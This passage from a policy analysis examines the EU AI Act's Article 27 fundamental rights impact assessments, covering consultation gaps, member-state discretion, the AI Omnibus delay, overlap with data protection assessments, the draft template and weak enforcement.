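The text clearly supports the coalition's criticism on consultation. Recital 96 says only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, also criticises the "minimal procedural safeguards". Mantelero considers the lack of a consultation requirement contrary to good practice in impact assessment, though he found Parliament's version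 rather limited too, because it did not specify how much information deployers had to give the people they consulted.

Lasek-Markey and Hogan show why this matters for vulnerable groups. An assessor who considers sex, religion and ethnicity one at a time can miss discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. The benefits software, for example, might work tolerably for women and for migrants but badly for migrant women. Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that the EU's Court of Justice has so far refused to recognise discrimination on combined grounds, including in cases about Muslim women dismissed for wearing headscarves. A good FRIA could therefore protect people who may have no remedy in court.

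Part (c) is broad enough for this, since a deployer can name any group. But Article 27 does not prompt deployers to look for such groups, whereas the coalition's item on marginalised people and existing inequalities would have. It also does not involve the people most likely to notice the problem.

Lasek-Markey and Hogan also argue that an assessment organised around individual rights can miss harm to society as a whole, such as the effect of AI-generated falsehoods on an election. Article 27 lacks the separate item on harm to the public interest that was in the coalition's draft.

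#### Is the secrecy justified?

The coalition objected that the public would not learn that a police or migration authority was using a high-risk system. Article 49 confirms this for the EU database. The coalition also criticised an exemption from notifying the regulator for "exceptional reasons of public security". That exemption is narrower than it sounds because it refers to Article 46(1), which lets a regulator temporarily allow a system into use before the provider has completed the conformity assessment. The regulator therefore already knows about the system.

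The police have some legitimate secrets, but the coalition's draft made no allowance for them. AlgorithmWatch's 2021 proposal for a public register was more moderate because it accepted exceptions where confidentiality required them. The Act removes whole policy areas from public view, whether or not a particular entry contains anything sensitive. This includes software that helps officials assess asylum applications, where it is harder to see how a short public summary would endanger an investigation. The Act does not apply to systems used solely for national security, so they need no FRIA.

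### Can member states require more?

In 2021 AlgorithmWatch asked that member states keep the freedom to set stricter rules for ADM systems. Gill-Pedro argues that member states largely have this freedom when regulating public authorities. The Act fully fixes the duties of providers, so member states cannot add to them, but Article 27 sets only a minimum for deployers. Nobody is obliged to use a high-risk system, so an authority may examine such a system more thoroughly than the Act requires, or decide not to use it.

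Recital 1 seems to contradict this, since it says the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Gill-Pedro's answer draws on *Keck and Mithouard*, a 1993 judgment on the free movement of goods. The Court of Justice distinguished rules about a product, such as its ingredients or packaging, from rules about how shops sell it, such as opening hours. Rules on selling are generally permissible if they affect domestic and foreign goods equally.

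Gill-Pedro puts an authority's decision about whether to use AI in the same class as opening hours. Such a decision may reduce a provider's sales, but it does not keep the product out of the country. Similarly, a university does not have to consult Swedish meat producers before it serves more vegetarian food. On this view, a council could even assess a spam filter, which the Act treats as minimal-risk, if it feared that the filter might discard emails from suicidal people. Authorities may not, however, favour domestic suppliers, impose a complete ban or coordinate their decisions to divide up the market.

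The argument is persuasive for a city deciding about its own software. It is weaker for a national law that requires every authority to consult affected people and publish the full assessment, because such a law looks more like the general restriction on use that Recital 1 describes. But opening hours are often set by national law too, so the analogy does not fail just because the law is national.

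The argument gives little support for a FRIA duty on private employers, since a state that regulates companies' use of AI is not deciding what to buy for itself. Article 2(11), which Gill-Pedro mentions as an important exception, may help here because it allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. A government could try to base a FRIA duty for recruitment software on Article 2(11), but it would have to show that the provision protects applicants as well as existing staff.

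If Gill-Pedro is right, a member state could restore much of what the coalition lost, at least for its own authorities. It could require the legality check, the consultation and fuller publication, and bar authorities from using systems whose harms they cannot mitigate. AlgorithmWatch would have to win those rules separately in each country.

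## Will the assessments protect people in practice?

No organisation has to carry out a FRIA before 2 December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well Article 27 works. Its prospects are easier to judge than they were in 2024, because researchers have since interviewed organisations that use high-risk AI and the European Commission has drafted the form that deployers will have to fill in. On this evidence, the duty should help most where the deployer is conscientious or an outside body is watching, but a deployer that wants to do the minimum will face little pressure to do more.

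### When does the duty start?

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed it by sixteen months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, postpones three whole sections of the AI Act for Annex III systems. Article 27 is in the third of these sections, although the regulation's new list of dates does not name it.

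The European Union's two main reasons were that technical standards were late and that national authorities were not being set up on time. The first reason applies mainly to providers, who use the standards to show that their systems meet the Act's requirements. A deployer can work out whom its software may affect without a technical standard, but it needs information from the provider to describe the risks. The provider's duty to supply that information starts on the same day as the deployer's duty to carry out a FRIA. If FRIAs had started earlier, many deployers would have had little of the information they needed.

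AlgorithmWatch opposed the delay. It was one of nine organisations behind EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from June. The organisations argued that the EU should have dealt with these problems through timely guidance and better-resourced authorities, and urged Parliament to reject the Omnibus altogether. They also warned that providers now have a reason to put systems on the market before the deadline.

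That warning concerns Article 111(2) of the Act, which exempts high-risk systems on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 from the new duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The 2024 version of the Act already set that deadline, so the Omnibus delayed the start of the duties for authorities but did not extend the deadline.

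A city that began using its benefits software in 2025 therefore has until August 2030 to assess it, while a bank with a credit-scoring system of the same age has no deadline. The exemption may also cover some future uses because, according to the preamble of the Omnibus, it extends to later copies of the same model if the design stays the same. An insurer that first used a pricing system in 2029 could argue that it needed no FRIA because the vendor had launched the product in 2027. This reading fits badly with the purpose of Article 27, which concerns the deployer's use and not the product's design. But the exemption applies to "operators", which under the Act include deployers.

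The rule for authorities is also odd, because Article 27 applies to the first use of a system, and the city will have first used its software five years before the 2030 deadline. If that exempted the city, the deadline would have little effect on FRIAs, so the city presumably still has to assess the software.

### Can a data protection assessment take its place?

The Omnibus also rewrote paragraph 4 of Article 27, which covers how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. In the 2024 version, where a DPIA already met one of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA was to "complement" it. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA in its FRIA, or copy them into it. Paragraph 5 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, to develop a FRIA template, which must now allow for such references and copies where relevant.

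There is a good case for this change, because both assessments start from the same facts, such as what the software does and which staff use it, and writing these down twice gives people no extra protection. The nine organisations accepted this, calling cross-references "not necessarily problematic" where the DPIA actually covers the same issue. They welcomed the survival of FRIAs, which they said industry had wanted to remove or replace. But they fear that deployers will declare that the DPIA covers everything and carry out only part of the FRIA, or none of it.

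The new wording lets deployers rely on a DPIA only for obligations that it already meets. A DPIA about data security does not identify the groups that a system may harm, so it cannot replace that part of the FRIA. But the deployer is the first to judge which obligations the DPIA meets, and an authority will notice a mistake only if it compares the two documents. In this respect, it is safer for the city to copy the relevant passages into the FRIA than to refer to them, because the authority may have to ask for a document that is only cited.

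Much also depends on the quality of DPIAs. CECU (2025), like Lawrence-Archer and Mantelero, considers them poor, and adds that they often involve no public participation. It also says that the risk assessments large online platforms write under the EU's Digital Services Act use vague metrics and involve civil society very little. Both kinds of assessment are discouraging precedents for FRIAs, and they are the nearest ones in EU law.

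But a thorough DPIA can supply some of what Article 27 leaves out. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan network for data protection officers, combines the two assessments. Its DPIA part covers whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate, and what the people whose data the system uses think of it. Both items come from the GDPR and are missing from Article 27. The DPIA part would not apply to a system that uses no personal data.

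### What will the official template ask?

The AI Office released a draft of the template on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use the final version to prepare their FRIA and notify the market surveillance authority. The template's questions will therefore largely determine what a FRIA contains.

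The draft template follows the structure of Article 27(1), with questions to guide deployers through the assessment. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an advisory body, contributed to it. A draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out an assessment and when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The final notice could settle the doubt about systems already in use. The AI Office also plans to turn the template into an online tool.

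Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test the template on one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, the AI Office will aim for a balance of sectors, sizes and member states. The test should show whether officials understand the questions, but is less likely to show whether the answers are useful to the people affected, because the call was for deployers only and organisations that intend to do the minimum will rarely volunteer.

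Everyone else can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked the Commission to consult the public meaningfully while developing the template, and to write guidance on conducting FRIAs. The Commission has partly done both. But the public consultation began only once the AI Office had a complete draft, and its two months include the Christmas holidays.

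Article 27(1) leaves out consultation, proportionality and prevention, but the AI Office could ask about them under the existing headings of its template. Under part (c), it could ask how the deployer found out which groups the system affects; under part (d), whether there are less intrusive alternatives; and under part (f), what the deployer has already done to reduce the risks. The template cannot create new legal duties, so a deployer could answer that it consulted nobody, but it would have to write this down and send it to a regulator. The canton in AlgorithmWatch's parole example similarly had to admit that no one handled prisoners' challenges.

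Other organisations have already written more demanding models, and CECU compares four of them. The Dutch government's tool brings together people from several disciplines and encourages them to reflect, but it can become superficial without a facilitator. The Catalan data protection authority adapted its model to the AI Act but included no specific guidance on public participation. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA that involves stakeholders, ranks the ways of reducing harm and includes the option of stopping the project. That option comes closest to the coalition's demand that deployers not use a system whose harms they cannot mitigate.

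The fourth model, a draft by a group that ECNL led, requires a multidisciplinary team. AlgorithmWatch's influence is most direct here. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights say that AlgorithmWatch and Michele Loi, who wrote AlgorithmWatch's 2021 tool, contributed extensively to the questionnaire in their finished guide, which is mainly for public authorities. An authority can use the questionnaire to think a project through, but it will still have to submit the official template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) also has a section on participation, but it offers advice to EU-funded researchers and has no legal force.

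### Do deployers recognise risks to people's rights?

A questionnaire is of limited use if the people who fill it in can't recognise a risk to fundamental rights. The best evidence on whether they can comes from FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), which is based on interviews with providers, deployers and AI experts in several countries, including Germany and Ireland.

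FRA found that the organisations assessed their systems but did not systematically consider risks to fundamental rights. Awareness of these risks had increased somewhat since FRA's earlier work in 2020 but was still limited. Measures to reduce the risks were fragmented and did not cover all of them. In the benefits example, an official used to assessing systems this way might list unauthorised access to the claimants' files under part (d) but never check whether the software treats single parents worse than others.

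The interviews cannot show how common these failings are across Europe. They also describe practice before Article 27 applies, so they do not show how deployers will behave once they have a legal duty and a form to complete. Organisations that agree to talk to a rights agency are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the typical deployer is probably worse prepared.

FRA recommends guidance with examples, templates or questionnaires, training, and advice on detecting bias. It also wants better evidence on which ways of assessing and reducing risks work. The AI Office's draft meets some of these recommendations, and FRA contributed to it, which is a reason for some optimism about the draft's questions.

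The 2024 Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the Omnibus, they must take measures to support this knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level. EDRi and the other organisations warned that this could lower the quality of FRIAs and make staff less able to challenge a system's output.

But the Omnibus also makes some risks easier to find. Under the new Article 4a, deployers of high-risk systems may in exceptional cases process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. A city could then check whether its software gives migrants lower scores, which is difficult without knowing who the migrants are. Article 4a does not require such checks, and a city that uses sensitive data for one must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.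 EDRi and its partners, including AlgorithmWatch, object that this could make the use of sensitive data in AI routine. Their objection is reasonable on privacy grounds, but it is in some tension with the demand for assessments that find discrimination.

### What happens after a bad assessment?

Suppose the city tells the market surveillance authority that the software wrongly gives single parents low scores and that the city has no remedy yet. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or even reply, and it sets no waiting period before the city can start using the software.

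The authority does have general powers. Under Article 79 of the Act, it can investigate a system it has reason to believe endangers fundamental rights, and can order changes or take the system off the market. Article 82 lets it demand measures even when a high-risk system complies with the Act. A FRIA that reports a serious problem could prompt such an investigation. So could a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can make under Article 85.

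This gives deployers an incentive to be vague, since a candid assessment may lead to an investigation and a vague one probably won't. Heavy penalties for missing or worthless assessments would correct this, but the Act does not guarantee them. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaches of listed duties. These include the deployer's general duties under Article 26, but not the duty to carry out FRIAs under Article 27. The Omnibus added cooperation between suppliers and providers to the list, but not FRIAs.

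A breach of Article 27 is still punishable. Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators. These may be fines, warnings or non-monetary measures, so a bank that skips its FRIA could face a large fine in one country and a warning in another. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, the main group Article 27 covers. In a country that exempts them, the city could face an order or bad publicity, but not a fine.

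Oddly, fines back the duty to publish more firmly than the duty to carry out the assessment. Article 26 repeats public authorities' duty to register their systems with a summary of the FRIA, so failure to register can bring a fine of up to €15 million, at least in countries that fine public bodies. Supplying misleading information is a separate offence only when an authority has requested the information, so it does not cover a misleading FRIA, which the deployer submits without a request.

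The AI Office has wider powers than national authorities. Under the new Article 75c, it can impose fines up to the limits in Article 99(4) for breaches of any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. But it supervises only certain systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It can act against deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group, which is true of few cities, hospitals or insurers.

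#### Can other public bodies step in?

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights may be more interested in a FRIA than a regulator whose main experience is with product safety. Article 77 lets them obtain documents they need for their work. This power matters most for police assessments, which the public cannot see. An equality body that suspected a police face-search system of misidentifying Black people more often than others could ask for the force's FRIA. If the documents were not enough, it could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

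The Omnibus now requires these bodies to send their requests under the Act to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the deployer if necessary and answer without undue delay. EDRi and its partners expect this to make access harder and weaken independent oversight. Bodies can still approach the deployer directly where other laws give them that power, so the effect will vary from country to country.

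Outsiders also may not know when a provider's use of the Article 6 exemption has freed its customers from doing a FRIA. The Commission wanted to abolish the public registration of exempt systems. Lawmakers kept it, but providers no longer have to state in the register why they consider a system exempt or in which member states it is available. A campaign group that finds the entry will have to work out whether the exemption is justified and whether any authority in its country uses the software.

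All of this assumes that the authorities have time to read what they receive. FRA calls on the EU and its member states to give the authorities sufficient funding, staff and technical support. The slow start of national authorities was one of the official reasons for postponing the duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.
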